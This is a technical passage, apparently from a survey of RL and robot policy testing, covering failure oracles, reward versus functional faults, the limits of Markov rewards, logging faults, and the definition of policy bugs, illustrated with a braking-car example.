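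In that work, the policy receives the machine's memory state as part of its observation. A tester can instead give the memory only to the oracle, but this may make the test unfair. If the braking car's policy receives the gap and speed but not b, and has no memory of its own, it cannot tell whether it still needs to test the brakes.

### Generating a check for every step

Writing a condition for every step of hundreds of robot tasks would take a lot of work. Valle and colleagues therefore built MANGO, which uses language models to write the checks from the instructions given to the robot. The models first break a set of instructions into reusable actions, such as "pick up" and "place". They then write a condition for each action using the simulator's functions. For example, to check that a robot has picked up a can of soup, the oracle tests whether the can is above a certain height and touching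 the gripper. Finally, for each new instruction, the models select the actions and their order. At every stage, one model proposes an answer, others check it for mistakes, and another accepts or rejects it.

Valle and colleagues compared these step checks with the benchmark developers' handwritten final-state checks on 34 household tasks from two simulated benchmarks. The two kinds of check agreed in 91% of 2,814 runs. The runs reused recorded starting situations with different versions of the generated checks, so they cover fewer than 2,814 independent situations. High agreement is also an imperfect measure of success, because step checks are meant to disagree with final-state checks that miss a failure.

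The 263 disagreements are therefore more informative. Valle and colleagues inspected them by hand, and their explanations and per-task counts give this breakdown:

| Cause | Runs | Step check | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generated check had a mistake, such as the wrong object | 93 | fail | pass |
| Simulated objects bounced out of a container or stuck to the robot's hand | 97 | pass | fail |
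| Similar physics problems in other tasks | 38 | fail | pass |
| The robot did a step wrongly but reached the right final state | 25 | fail | pass |
| No specific explanation | 10 | fail | pass |

(The paper's text gives 48 runs for the fourth row, but its per-task counts add up to 25, and only that number fits the total.)

The step checks found procedural failures that the final-state checks had missed, including the bottle in the doorway, but these made up only about a tenth of the disagreements. Mistakes in the generated checks were almost four times as common.

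In 48 of the runs in the second row, the robot put an object into a container and the object then bounced out. Valle and colleagues attribute this to unrealistic physics and consider the task achieved. These runs can also be read as failures that the step check missed, because the object ended up outside and the check passed on a condition that had been true earlier. Valle and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether a condition stays true requires extra monitoring. Until a tester adds it, a final-state check remains useful alongside the step checks.

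A sensible condition can still give the wrong result if the function that evaluates it is faulty. In one of the benchmarks, the function that checked whether the robot had lifted an object measured height from the ground. In some scenes the threshold was lower than the tabletop, so every object resting on the table counted as lifted. A gripper that merely touched a can could then complete the "pick up" step, and the oracle would attribute the failure to a later step. In the other benchmark, a function miscalculated the distance between the robot's hand and an object.

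The oracles correctly identified the first failed step in 50% of the failed runs that Valle and colleagues inspected before correcting these two functions, and in 78% afterwards. After the correction, the figure was 100% in the benchmark with the table problem but 70% in the other, where objects still sometimes stuck to the robot's hand. A tester could have caught the table problem easily by evaluating the function at the start of a run, before the robot had lifted anything.

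A check that runs without errors is not necessarily useful. When Valle and colleagues removed the stage that breaks instructions into actions, the share of generated checks that ran without errors rose from 80% to 99% in one benchmark. Most of these checks left out several intermediate steps and mainly tested the final outcome, which is easier to program.

### What the recorded states leave out

An oracle can only use what is in the record. Suppose somebody leaves a traffic cone in the braking car's path, 5 cells from the wall. Starting from (8, 2), the car moves from gap 6 to gap 4 and runs over the cone without slowing down. If the log contains only gaps and speeds, it is identical to the log of a run without a cone. An oracle that reads only this log must give both runs the same verdict, even though only one is harmful. Changing the oracle's condition cannot fix this, so the tester has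 to record the cone's position and run the test again.

Even that may not be enough, because the log contains no state with a gap of exactly 5. The oracle has to compare successive states and check whether the car passed over the cone between them. Real simulators and cameras also record at intervals, so they can miss an event shorter than the interval.

For robots, the available variables depend on the simulator. Valle and colleagues point out that their checks don't cover contact forces, smoothness of movement or collision avoidance. Each would need its own requirement and a simulator function that measures it.

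In other cases the record contains evidence of the failure, but nobody wrote a condition to detect it. ARMBench, one of the datasets in *RoboGrade*, includes runs in which a robot opened a package or broke it apart while moving it. Such a run passes a condition that checks only whether the package reached its destination. If the log includes the state of the packaging, the tester can add a condition later, but somebody first has to realise that torn packaging matters.

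It is also hard to tell from the states why a run failed. Suppose the car is at (2, 2) and the policy issues a brake command, but a broken wire stops it from reaching the brakes. The car keeps moving at speed 2 and hits the wall. The recorded states, (2, 2) and (0, 2), are the same as if the policy had never issued the command. If the log also contains the action, the fault is visible, because an action of −1 should have reduced the speed to 1.

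Zhu, Li and Tang (2026), in *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, tried to detect robot-arm commands that are within the permitted range but have the wrong meaning, for instance because two axes are swapped or "open the gripper" means "close". They trained statistical models on normal combinations of state, action and next state, then altered the recorded actions and checked whether the models raised an alarm. The best model detected 65.7% of the altered steps, with false alarms on 2.5% of normal steps.

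The method works only within narrow limits. An earlier version caught 3.4% of cases in which the command was off by a small constant amount. On three tasks from a different robot dataset, it caught between 10.6% and 12.1% of the faults. The experiment replayed old recordings, so the next state always resulted from the original command, not the altered one. Zhu and colleagues warn that the absence of an alarm does not show that the interface is correct.

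### When the oracle has more information than the policy

The CARLA policies that Pang and colleagues tested choose steering and acceleration from camera images, while the oracle checks whether a collision took place. This is a better way to decide whether a run failed, because the result doesn't depend on what the cameras showed.

However, a verdict of failure can be correct even when the policy could not have anticipated the failure. Suppose the braking car's policy receives only the gap, and the tester requires the car to stop exactly one cell from the wall. The starting states (3, 1) and (3, 2) give the policy the same observation, a gap of 3, so a deterministic policy must choose the same action in both.

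| First action at gap 3 | Starting from (3, 1) | Starting from (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | stops at gap 3, a failure | reaches (2, 1) and can still pass |
| 0 | reaches (2, 1) and can still pass | reaches (1, 2) and will crash |
| +1 | reaches (1, 2) and will crash | crashes at once |

Each start has an action that leads to a pass, but no single action works for both. Every deterministic policy that receives only the gap will therefore fail at least one of these tests. Memory would not help, because the conflict arises on the first step, when there is nothing to remember. The oracle's verdict is correct for both runs. To tell that the policy lacked the information it needed, however, the tester must record what the policy observed as well as the sequence of true states.

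### When the oracle has less information

The opposite problem arises when the oracle reads only the policy's observations, or some other incomplete record. Suppose the braking car's distance sensor always reports one cell too many. From (8, 2), the true gaps are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, but the sensor reports 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. At a true gap of 2, the policy receives a reading of 3 and holds its speed, so the car crashes. An oracle that reads the true gaps fails the run, but one that reads the sensor passes it, because the error that caused the crash also keeps every reported gap above 0. A careful tester might still notice that the run ended while the car was moving at speed 2, which should happen only in a crash.

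Outside a simulator, nobody has a complete record of the true state, and testers increasingly use models that judge a robot from video. These models may lack information that the robot had, such as its joint positions. Navasardyan and colleagues gave eleven of them the task instruction, a checklist of steps and all available camera views. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, was 89.7% accurate at deciding whether the robot had completed the task, averaged over completed and uncompleted tasks. It also correctly classified more than 93% of the clips in which nothing harmful happened, but the figure was only 34.1% for clips with severe harm and for those with three or more retries. The model placed fewer than half of the harmful events and retries at roughly the right time.

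These errors are especially serious in a safety test, because a judge that misses severe harm passes the runs that most need attention. The true detection rate may be even lower, because the reference labels also came from video. Another model produced most of the labels, and people reviewed about half. If a robot's arm blocked the camera's view while an object cracked, the labels would omit the damage too, and the judge's pass would count as correct.

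## Which failures can be seen in the reward?

Training a policy by reinforcement learning requires a reward function, which a tester can reuse for testing. The tester adds up the rewards in a run and marks the run as failed if the total is too low. This requires only one number per run and no list of forbidden states.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call a run that fails this check a reward fault, as opposed to a functional fault, which is a run with a forbidden state in it. With a threshold τ, a run with return G is a reward fault if

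G ≤ τ

Functional faults and reward faults do not always occur together. A driverless car that ignores a stop sign commits a functional fault, but it may arrive sooner, which raises its return if the reward depends on arrival time. A car that stops at every sign but arrives an hour late commits a reward fault without endangering anyone.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also describe a car on a motorway that receives a positive reward for each time step above 60 mph and a negative one for each step below it. The run lasts 10 seconds or until a collision. With τ = 100, driving at 25 mph throughout is a reward fault. The reward has no term for collisions, so a car that collides loses only the reward it would have received in the time left, which is almost nothing if the collision happens in the last tenth of a second.

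All four combinations of faults occur with the braking car, if the pass mark is τ = 0:

| Start (gap, speed) | What happens | Return | Functional fault | Reward fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | stops at gap 1 | 1 | no | no |
| (8, 3) | hits the wall | 3 | yes | no |
| (8, 1) | stops at gap 2 | −1 | no | yes |
| (3, 2) | hits the wall | −1 | yes | yes |

### Why a total can hide a crash

Over a whole run, the braking car's rewards add up to

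G = cells moved − steps taken − 2 (if it crashes).

From (8, 3), the car covers 8 cells in 3 steps and hits the wall, so G = 8 − 3 − 2 = 3. From (8, 1), it covers 6 cells in 7 steps and stops safely, so G = 6 − 7 = −1. With a pass mark of 0, the crash would therefore pass and the safe run would fail.

A lower pass mark might pass both runs and a higher one might fail both, but no pass mark can fail the crash and pass the safe run. The problem is worse in the last two rows of the table, where a safe stop and a crash have the same return, so any rule that uses only the return must treat them alike.

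A single reward does not always show whether a run crashed either. The last reward is −1 both in the crash from (8, 3), where it is 2 − 1 − 2, and in the safe run from (8, 1), where it is 0 − 1. A tester with the whole list of rewards could work out that 2, 2, −1 must have been a crash, since the car cannot go from speed 3 to speed 0 in one step. But that requires reconstructing the states, and it would be easier to log them.

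In some tasks, the return is an exact failure oracle because the reward measures only what the requirement covers. In the version of Cart Pole that Lin and colleagues tested, the policy receives a reward of 1 for every step until it fails, up to 500, so any return below 500 means the policy failed. In their version of Mountain Car, the reward is −1 per step and the car fails if it needs more than 200 steps, so the return again separates failures from passes.

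A designer can also choose rewards whose sums are easy to decode. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must complete three sub-tasks in order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. If the agent can collect each reward only once, the possible totals are 0, 1, 3 and 13, and each total shows how many sub-tasks it completed.

### Raising the penalty

The obvious repair is a larger penalty for crashing. If the penalty is K, the crash from (8, 3) returns 8 − 3 − K = 5 − K. This is below the safe run's −1 when K is greater than 6. With K = 7, the crash returns −2, and a pass mark of −1.5 gives both runs the right verdict. (The old pass mark of 0 would fail both.)

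That penalty is not enough for other starts. From (21, 2), the car hits the wall after 11 steps with a return of 21 − 11 − 7 = 3, which is higher than the −1 for a safe run at speed 1 from any distance. The return from a crash at a higher speed increases with the length of the approach, so the necessary penalty grows with the largest gap in the test set. Discounting weakens the penalty, because crashes come at the end of a run. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 on the 50th step reduces the return by only about 0.6.

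A penalty that is too small also affects training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may choose a collision with a penalty of 100 if it expects more reward elsewhere. The original braking-car reward has this problem. From (8, 1), the best safe run uses speeds 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, for a return of 2. Speeds of 2, 3 and 3 drive the car into the wall but give a return of 3. A policy that learns to maximise this return would crash, and it would score higher than the best safe policy in a test based on the same return.

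More fundamentally, the repair requires the designer to know the failure in advance. To subtract K for a crash, the program has to detect the crash, which takes the same condition C(s) that a state-based oracle uses. A tester who has C(s) can apply it directly, without choosing K. If nobody thought of the failure, as with the traffic cone that the car runs over, there is no penalty and the return does not change.

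The same pass mark may not even suit two different start states. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a review of ways to represent goals, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that a value such as 4.3 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. They describe potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards without changing which policies are best. It assigns each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If there is no discounting and terminal states have a potential of 0, these additions sum to −Φ(s₀) over a run, so the total reward changes by an amount that depends on the start state s₀.

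Suppose Φ is −5 in (8, 1) and 0 everywhere else. The safe run from (8, 1) now returns −1 + 5 = 4, which is more than the crash from (8, 3), which still returns 3. The best policy from each start is the same as before. Comparing returns is much more meaningful between two policies that start from the same state than between runs from different states.

### Whether a low return counts as a failure

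CureFuzz, a testing tool by He and colleagues, looks for what they call catastrophic failures, such as a collision or a walking robot's fall. They explicitly exclude a run whose return drops below a threshold τ if no catastrophe occurs. The advantage is that every reported failure is an event somebody has defined as a catastrophe, and nobody has to justify a particular value of τ.

It also means that CureFuzz would pass the car that drives at 25 mph on a motorway, and that a policy that never moves would look safest. CureFuzz would also pass a delivery robot that circles the car park until its time runs out, unless the tester had defined that as a crash.

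Testing for reward faults catches these policies if the reward includes progress or speed. But it misses crashes like the one from (8, 3), and it can fail a policy only because the start state is hard. From (1, 1), no policy for the braking car can earn more than −1, so even an optimal policy fails if the pass mark is 0.

Zolfagharian and colleagues define both kinds of fault but search only for functional ones, which they consider more critical. That priority is sensible when test runs take a lot of computation. Once a run has finished, though, checking its return as well takes almost no extra computation, and a tester can report the two verdicts separately. Combining them in one score would bring back the original problem, because a fast journey could make up for a crash.

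### Keeping harm separate from reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends measuring reward and harm separately during training too, using a constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a set limit. For the braking car, the cost could be 1 for hitting the wall and 0 otherwise.

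A policy can meet a budget for average cost and still violate the safety condition in individual runs, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes. For example, if the budget is 0.01 and the car crashes in one of 100 equally likely starts, the policy is within budget. *Safe Score Matching* instead requires the condition to hold at every step, which is also how a state-based oracle checks a run.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, proved that no single reward can represent a strict preference for safety. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of a catastrophe, however small, is worse than any safe outcome. To see why a penalty cannot achieve this, let a fast safe trip be worth 1, a slow safe trip 0 and a crash −K. A fast trip with a crash probability of ε has an expected value of

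(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−K) = 1 − ε(1 + K).

This is positive whenever ε is less than 1/(1 + K). With K = 99, the driver prefers the fast trip when the crash risk is below 1%. A larger K lowers that limit, but no finite K brings it to zero.

Shakerinava and colleagues replace the single reward with two numbers. They compare policies first on their probability of staying safe, and on expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. This is called a lexicographic comparison because it works like alphabetical order.

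Taken literally, Safety First would keep most cars parked, since driving always carries some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, in a simulator where the smallest avoidable crash risk is one in a thousand, a large finite penalty for crashing could produce the same choices as Safety First.

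### Requirements that no reward can express

Some requirements cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, which researchers call a Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, and a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each way can specify tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

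A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the braking car passes two pillars on its way to the wall. It can pass each one on the left (L) or on the right (R), and the rule is that it must choose the same side both times. LL and RR are acceptable, while LR and RL are not. Let the first pillar pay a_L or a_R, depending on the side, and the second b_L or b_R. If everything else about the run is the same, then

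G(LL) + G(RR) = a_L + b_L + a_R + b_R = G(LR) + G(RL).

For a pass mark to work, LL and RR must both score above it, and LR and RL must not. The total for LL and RR would then be greater than the total for LR and RL. But the two totals are equal whatever the four rewards are, so no pass mark can work.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a similar task, "always go in the same direction", and gives a more general reason. If two policies are both optimal for a Markov reward, any policy that mixes their actions is also optimal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues similarly about a requirement to choose different actions in two states.

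An oracle that reads the state sequence can check the pillar rule if the log includes the car's sideways position. It fails the run if the car passes the two pillars on different sides. The reward cannot express this rule because the state at the second pillar contains no record of the side taken at the first. If a variable m is added to the state to store that side, a reward of −1 for passing the second pillar on the other side is enough.

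This is the memory variable the previous section used for the brake test. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that extending the state in this way can resolve such counterexamples. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that once the state includes the memory of a monitor that tracks the requirement, a policy can achieve the monitor's goals optimally using only the current state.

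The number of states grows with the amount of history each state has to store. Storing one side at most doubles it. Storing the last ten speeds, with three possible speeds, can multiply it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that storing recent history becomes impractical for requirements that cover long periods, which is why researchers look for more compact memory.

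*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows a limitation of pass-or-fail rules. When neither the policy nor the environment is random, linear temporal logic, a standard notation for rules about order, can only sort policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst. A reward can rank them, so it is still useful for measuring how late or slow a policy is.

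Other requirements, called hyperproperties, compare several paths with each other. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) describes a firefighting agent and a medical agent on a nine-cell grid. The agents must put out three fires and rescue two victims while staying within two cells of each other. One possible reward scheme adds 50 for each fire put out and 10 for each victim rescued, and subtracts 100 if the agents lose contact or the medical agent enters a burning cell.

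With these rewards, the firefighter takes its own best route, and the medical agent has to pace back and forth to stay in range before it can reach a victim. The agents could have avoided this delay by coordinating their routes. Without discounting, the coordinated and uncoordinated plans both earn 3 × 50 + 2 × 10 = 170. The rewards can penalise the agents for losing contact, but the total does not show that one agent's route delayed the other.

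### Low returns as a clue

A tester can use the return to guide the search for failures without using it to decide whether a run failed. Many search methods start new tests near runs that passed with a low return, because a slightly harder start may produce a failure. This works well when the return falls gradually as failure approaches. In Mountain Car, a run that reaches the top in 190 steps returns −190 and is ten steps from failing, so searching nearby makes sense.

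The clue is weaker for policies that have learned their task well, because their returns are high almost everywhere. This was the starting point for Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues trained policies that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random tests and then measured how many tests each search method needed to find a first failure. These are the averages over 20 repetitions for random testing and for MDPFuzz, which uses returns to guide its search:

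| Task | Returns of passing runs | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | identical | 491.5 | 2,341.4 |
| Lunar Lander | low in a central region where the policy passes | 532.8 | 616.1 |
| Mountain Car | low around the failures | 2,177.1 | 96.0 |

In Cart Pole, every passing run returns 500, whether the pole barely moved or nearly fell, so the return identifies failures perfectly but cannot guide a search towards them. In Lunar Lander, low returns can lead the search to the wrong place. They led it towards the failures only in Mountain Car, and MDPFuzz's advantage there is smaller than it looks because it also received 2,000 passing runs before the count began. MDPFuzz searches for unfamiliar state sequences as well as low returns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward.

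In the braking-car example too, a search guided by low returns would spend much of its time on the slowest and safest starts. Every start at speed 1 has a return of −1 and ends safely, while the crash from (8, 3) has a return of 3. Lin and colleagues' own method does not use reward and gives priority to starts that should be hard for any policy.

### When the recorded reward is wrong

All of this assumes that the logged rewards are the ones the environment produced. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) is about errors that occur between the environment and the trainer, the program that collects the results and updates the policy. The two often run in separate processes or on separate machines, and a wrong value can pass between them without causing an error message.

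Gou and Lu introduced such faults deliberately while training policies on four simulated tasks. They replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, old values or values from another copy of the environment. They also rounded numbers, skipped steps and reported false endings. They varied how many values each fault affected, from a single value to every value it could affect, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. Two further faults corrupted only the trainer's log.

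They then tried two checks based on the learning curve, which shows how the return changes during training. One required the return to improve by a set amount. When a fault affected at most 10% of values, this check caught no more than one faulty run in ten on any task. Even when every value was wrong, it caught only 33% to 48%. The other check compared the final return with those of ten fault-free runs and caught at most 21% of faulty runs unless every value was wrong. It could not do much better, because changing the random seed moved the final return about as much as changing one value did.

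Most of the policies had still learned their tasks. Gou and Lu ran each final policy for 50 episodes in a fresh environment. Of the 728 runs that had a boundary fault and passed both curve checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free ones. Learning curves therefore showed reasonably well whether a policy had learned, but they were not a reliable check on whether its record was correct.

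The difference is clearest when every reward becomes zero. In Pendulum, where a policy has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, 0 is the best possible return. The logged return was 0, while the policies' true returns were between −1,196 and −1,639. A tester who compared only the final return with a pass mark would have recorded a perfect score. The first curve check caught these runs because a return that is always 0 never improves.

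Less dramatic errors of this kind occur in widely used software. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, the statistics left out the first reward and one step of every episode except an environment's first. Gou and Lu demonstrated this with five-step episodes with rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The true return was 15, but the later episodes appeared in the log with a return of 14 and a length of 4. Version 1.4 fixed the error.

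The same error would lower the braking car's return from 3 to 1 when the car starts at (8, 3). If it starts at (8, 1), the return would stay at −1 because the first reward is 0, and the error would show only in the number of steps, which would be 6 instead of 7.

The most reliable check was a step ledger, which keeps one record of what the environment received and returned and another of what the trainer sent and received. Comparing the two step by step caught all 585 faulty runs in which Gou and Lu used it, and identified where each fault began. On Pendulum, the ledger added a median of 3% to the training time. It does not catch errors that affect only the trainer's log. To catch those, Gou and Lu recommend counting episodes and returns at the environment.

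The study used one training program and tasks that give a reward at every step. Gou and Lu caution that faults may damage policies more when rewards are rare. If a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, losing that one reward leaves a successful episode with a return of 0.

A tester who has logged the states and actions can also recalculate the rewards. For the braking car, the tester counts the cells and steps, subtracts 2 for a crash and compares the result with the logged return. A mismatch reveals a corrupted record. But a ledger cannot detect an error inside the environment, and recalculating cannot detect a badly designed reward. The crash from (8, 3) earns 3 under the rules as written, so both checks would confirm that figure.

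## When is a failure the policy's fault?

An oracle can correctly report a crash that the policy could not have prevented. Suppose the braking car starts 3 cells from the wall at speed 3. If it brakes at once, it moves 2 cells, then 1 more, and hits the wall. With any other action it gets there sooner, so even the best possible policy would crash.

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022) argue in *Debugging a Policy* that a policy is not to blame for a failure that nothing could have avoided. Earlier testing methods searched for environment behaviour that led to a failure, which they say makes sense only where every failure is avoidable by design. They count a situation as a bug only if some other policy would do better in it.

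### Avoidable and unavoidable crashes

A state is solvable if some policy could avoid failure from it. For the braking car, this depends on the distance it needs to stop. If the car brakes at every step from speed v, its speeds are v − 1, v − 2 and so on down to 0, and it covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 cells.

No other way of stopping uses fewer cells, so the state (g, v) is solvable exactly when g > v(v − 1)/2. At speed 3, the car needs 3 cells to stop. From (3, 3) it cannot avoid the wall, but from (8, 3) it can stop with 5 cells to spare. The tested policy crashes from both states, but only the crash from (8, 3) is its fault.

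This is what happens when the tested policy drives from every start with a gap of 1 to 10 and a speed of 1 to 3:

| Starting speed | Safe stops | Avoidable crashes | Unavoidable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (gaps 3, 5, 7 and 9) | 1 (gap 1) |
| 3 | 0 | 7 (gaps 4 to 10) | 3 (gaps 1 to 3) |

Of the 15 crashes, 4 were unavoidable.

In practice, the share of failures that no policy could avoid can be much higher. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural-network policies on puzzles from planning competitions, in which a policy has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They generated test states by short random walks, which often led to dead ends. In a puzzle called Spanner, the policy reached the goal from only about 3 of 143 test states on average, but the goal was unreachable from all the others, so the policy had solved every solvable state. In Matching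 Blocksworld, only 1.1% of the states in which the policy failed were solvable, and in Floortile 4.6%.

### Comparing the policy with the best possible one

Steinmetz and colleagues write V^π(s) for the value that the tested policy π achieves from state s, and V*(s) for the best value that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

The tester chooses what V measures. If only crashes matter, V can be 1 for a run without a crash and 0 for a run with one. At (3, 3), the tested policy and the best policy both get 0, so there is no bug. At (8, 3), the tested policy gets 0 but the best policy gets 1, so (8, 3) is a bug state.

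V could also be the return, but then a badly designed reward can produce the wrong verdict. As the previous section showed, driving into the wall from (8, 1) can earn a higher return than any safe stop. With the return as V, (8, 1) is therefore a bug state even though the tested policy stops safely from there, and the best policy is one that crashes.

Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that it often makes sense to test a policy against a different objective from the one used in training. Avoiding failure is a "must-have" for a driving policy, but nobody can expect a learned policy to achieve the shortest possible travel time.

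Their definition assumes that the policy receives the whole state. If it receives less, V* may be achievable only by a policy with more information. In the earlier example where the car must stop exactly one cell from the wall, the starts (3, 1) and (3, 2) are both solvable, but no policy that receives only the gap can pass from both, so every such policy has a bug state. The remedy is to give the policy the car's speed as well.

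### Why confirming a bug is as hard as planning

To confirm a bug, the tester has to know that a better policy exists. If a policy never reaches its goal from any state, then a state is a bug for that policy exactly when some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal. A procedure that could always recognise bugs could therefore decide, for any planning problem, whether it has a solution. If V measures cost, the procedure would also have to recognise whether a solution has the lowest possible cost. This is a problem because people mostly train neural network policies for tasks where planning takes too long.

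Practical oracles therefore confirm some bugs and miss others. Planning researchers have developed many quick estimates that look useful here. An optimistic bound, h(s), is at least as good as the best achievable value. For a road journey, the straight-line distance is an optimistic bound, because no route can be shorter. A pessimistic bound, H(s), is no better than the best achievable value, and usually comes from a known solution.

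Suppose the tested policy takes 12 steps to reach its goal. If a planner finds a route with 9 steps, then H(s) = 9, and the policy wastes at least 3 steps even if nobody knows the shortest route. In symbols, where a lower value is better,

V*(s) ≤ H(s) < V^π(s),

so the difference between the tested policy and the best one is at least V^π(s) − H(s). An optimistic bound of 5 proves nothing, because the shortest route could have any length from 5 to 12, and at 12 the policy would be perfect.

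A tester might hope to learn more by comparing two states. If the policy's cost rises from s₀ to s by more than the best possible cost could have risen, the policy must be wasting effort at s. The best possible cost can rise by at most H(s) − h(s₀), so the tester would look for

V^π(s) − V^π(s₀) > H(s) − h(s₀).

Steinmetz and colleagues proved that this comparison adds nothing. No policy can beat an optimistic bound, so V^π(s₀) ≥ h(s₀). Adding the two inequalities gives V^π(s) > H(s). Whenever the comparison reveals a bug, then, the tester already has a solution at s that beats the policy's and could have confirmed the bug without s₀. The same holds in the opposite case, where s should be much easier than s₀ but the policy's cost barely falls.

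With bounds alone, the tester can confirm a bug only by producing something better than the tested policy. Optimistic bounds can still save time by ruling states out. When Steinmetz and colleagues generated test states, they skipped any action after which even an optimistic estimate put the goal out of reach.

For the braking car, the tester needs to try only one alternative, braking at every step, because if that doesn't prevent the crash, nothing will. Few tasks have one alternative that works whenever any would, so oracles usually have to search. One oracle in *Debugging a Policy* tries every sequence of up to two actions and then returns control to the tested policy. If the policy now reaches the goal, the original state was a bug. In three of the puzzles, a policy can undo the effects of every action, so the goal is reachable from every state and no search is needed to know that every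 failure was avoidable. The oracle confirmed 97.8% of the failures in Transport, 65.3% in Blocksworld and 19.8% in VisitAll.

Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, used an oracle that reuses known solutions. Suppose the oracle knows that reaching the goal from s costs at most 5, and can show that t is at least 2 cheaper than s. Then the goal costs at most 3 from t, and if the policy spends more than that, t is a bug. This fits the theorem, since the bound of 3 comes from a solution that beats the policy's. (Other oracles compare a state with an easier version of itself.)

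Their main aim was to generate test states that were more likely to be bugs, so they steered the random walks towards states from which the policy's route almost looped back on itself, took a detour, or failed to get steadily closer to the goal. In 12 of 18 combinations of policy type and puzzle, at least one of these methods produced a higher share of confirmed bugs than both an unguided walk and the older method, which favoured states with high-cost runs. In Elevator, the share was 75.0% for the unguided walk and 92.6% for the best new method. In Floortile, all the guided methods did worse than the unguided walk.

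The steering relied on estimated distances, so Eisenhut and colleagues also tried exact ones on the smaller puzzles. In theory, exact distances can reveal precisely which states are bugs, but using them usually brought only a modest improvement. They doubt that further methods of this kind will gain much, and think it is more important to find out which of a policy's decisions cause its bugs.

### The decision that makes a crash unavoidable

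A policy can start in a bug state and choose a perfectly good action there. This is the braking car's run from (8, 3):

| State | Cells needed to stop | Solvable | Action taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | 3 | yes | 0 | reaches (5, 3) |
| (5, 3) | 3 | yes | 0 | reaches (2, 3) |
| (2, 3) | 3 | no | −1 | hits the wall |

Holding the speed at (8, 3) does no harm, because the car could still brake from (5, 3) and stop at gap 2. Holding it again at (5, 3) is the faulty decision, because it leads to (2, 3), from which no policy can stop in time. The policy's decision to brake at (2, 3) is correct, although it comes too late.

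The number of bug states therefore depends on how long the run is. From (21, 2), the car passes through ten bug states before it crashes, but it makes only one faulty decision, at (3, 2). A tester who reported each bug state as a separate defect would report ten defects instead of one.

In a deterministic environment, a run that starts in a solvable state and ends in a crash contains exactly one faulty decision. At some step the run must move from a solvable state to an unsolvable one, and it can't move back, because a state with an action that leads to a solvable state is itself solvable.

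This argument does not extend to reaching a goal. Steinmetz and colleagues give an example with two states, s₁ and s₂. In each state, action b leads straight to the goal and action a leads to the other state. A policy that chooses a in both states will move back and forth forever. Neither choice is wrong alone, because the policy could still reach the goal by choosing b in the next state. They therefore define a bug by what eventually happens from a state, since this policy would have no bug under a definition based on single decisions.

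### When actions have uncertain outcomes

In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find the faulty decisions in safety tests. In their model, an action can have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities attached. A policy is safe in a state if following it from there can never lead to a forbidden state. A state is safe if some policy is safe there. A bug is a safe state in which the tested policy is unsafe. A faulty decision, or fault, is an action that can lead directly from a safe state to an unsafe one.

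This standard is demanding. On the icy road from the earlier example, braking fails one time in ten. The brakes could fail every time, so no state with a moving car is safe, and no crash would count as a bug, however late the policy braked. Comparing probabilities is more useful here. From (8, 1), the tested policy crashes with probability 0.01, while a policy that brakes from the start crashes only if the brakes fail eight times in a row, which has probability 0.00000001. If V is the probability of avoiding a crash, (8, 1) is a bug state under the definition of Steinmetz and colleagues. The worst-case standard suits tasks in which a careful policy can rule out failure.

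Jain and colleagues test a policy in three stages:

1. A fuzzer, a program that generates test cases, runs the policy and selects the possible outcomes that bring it closest to a forbidden state. Every outcome is one that the model allows, so the run could really happen.
2. An oracle takes the states in a failed run and searches for a safe alternative policy from each. The alternative doesn't have to reach a goal, and going round in circles forever counts as safe.
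3. A fault analysis works backwards through the run to find where it passed from a safe state to an unsafe one. It saves what it learns about later states and reuses it for earlier ones.

They tried this on neural-network policies for tasks such as balancing a pole, sorting a sliding-tile puzzle, and driving a truck that must not pass the end of a line. Like the braking car, the truck changes speed by one unit at a time and may fail when it tries to speed up or slow down. They tested the best available policies that were not completely safe, so the experiments do not show how often trained policies are unsafe.

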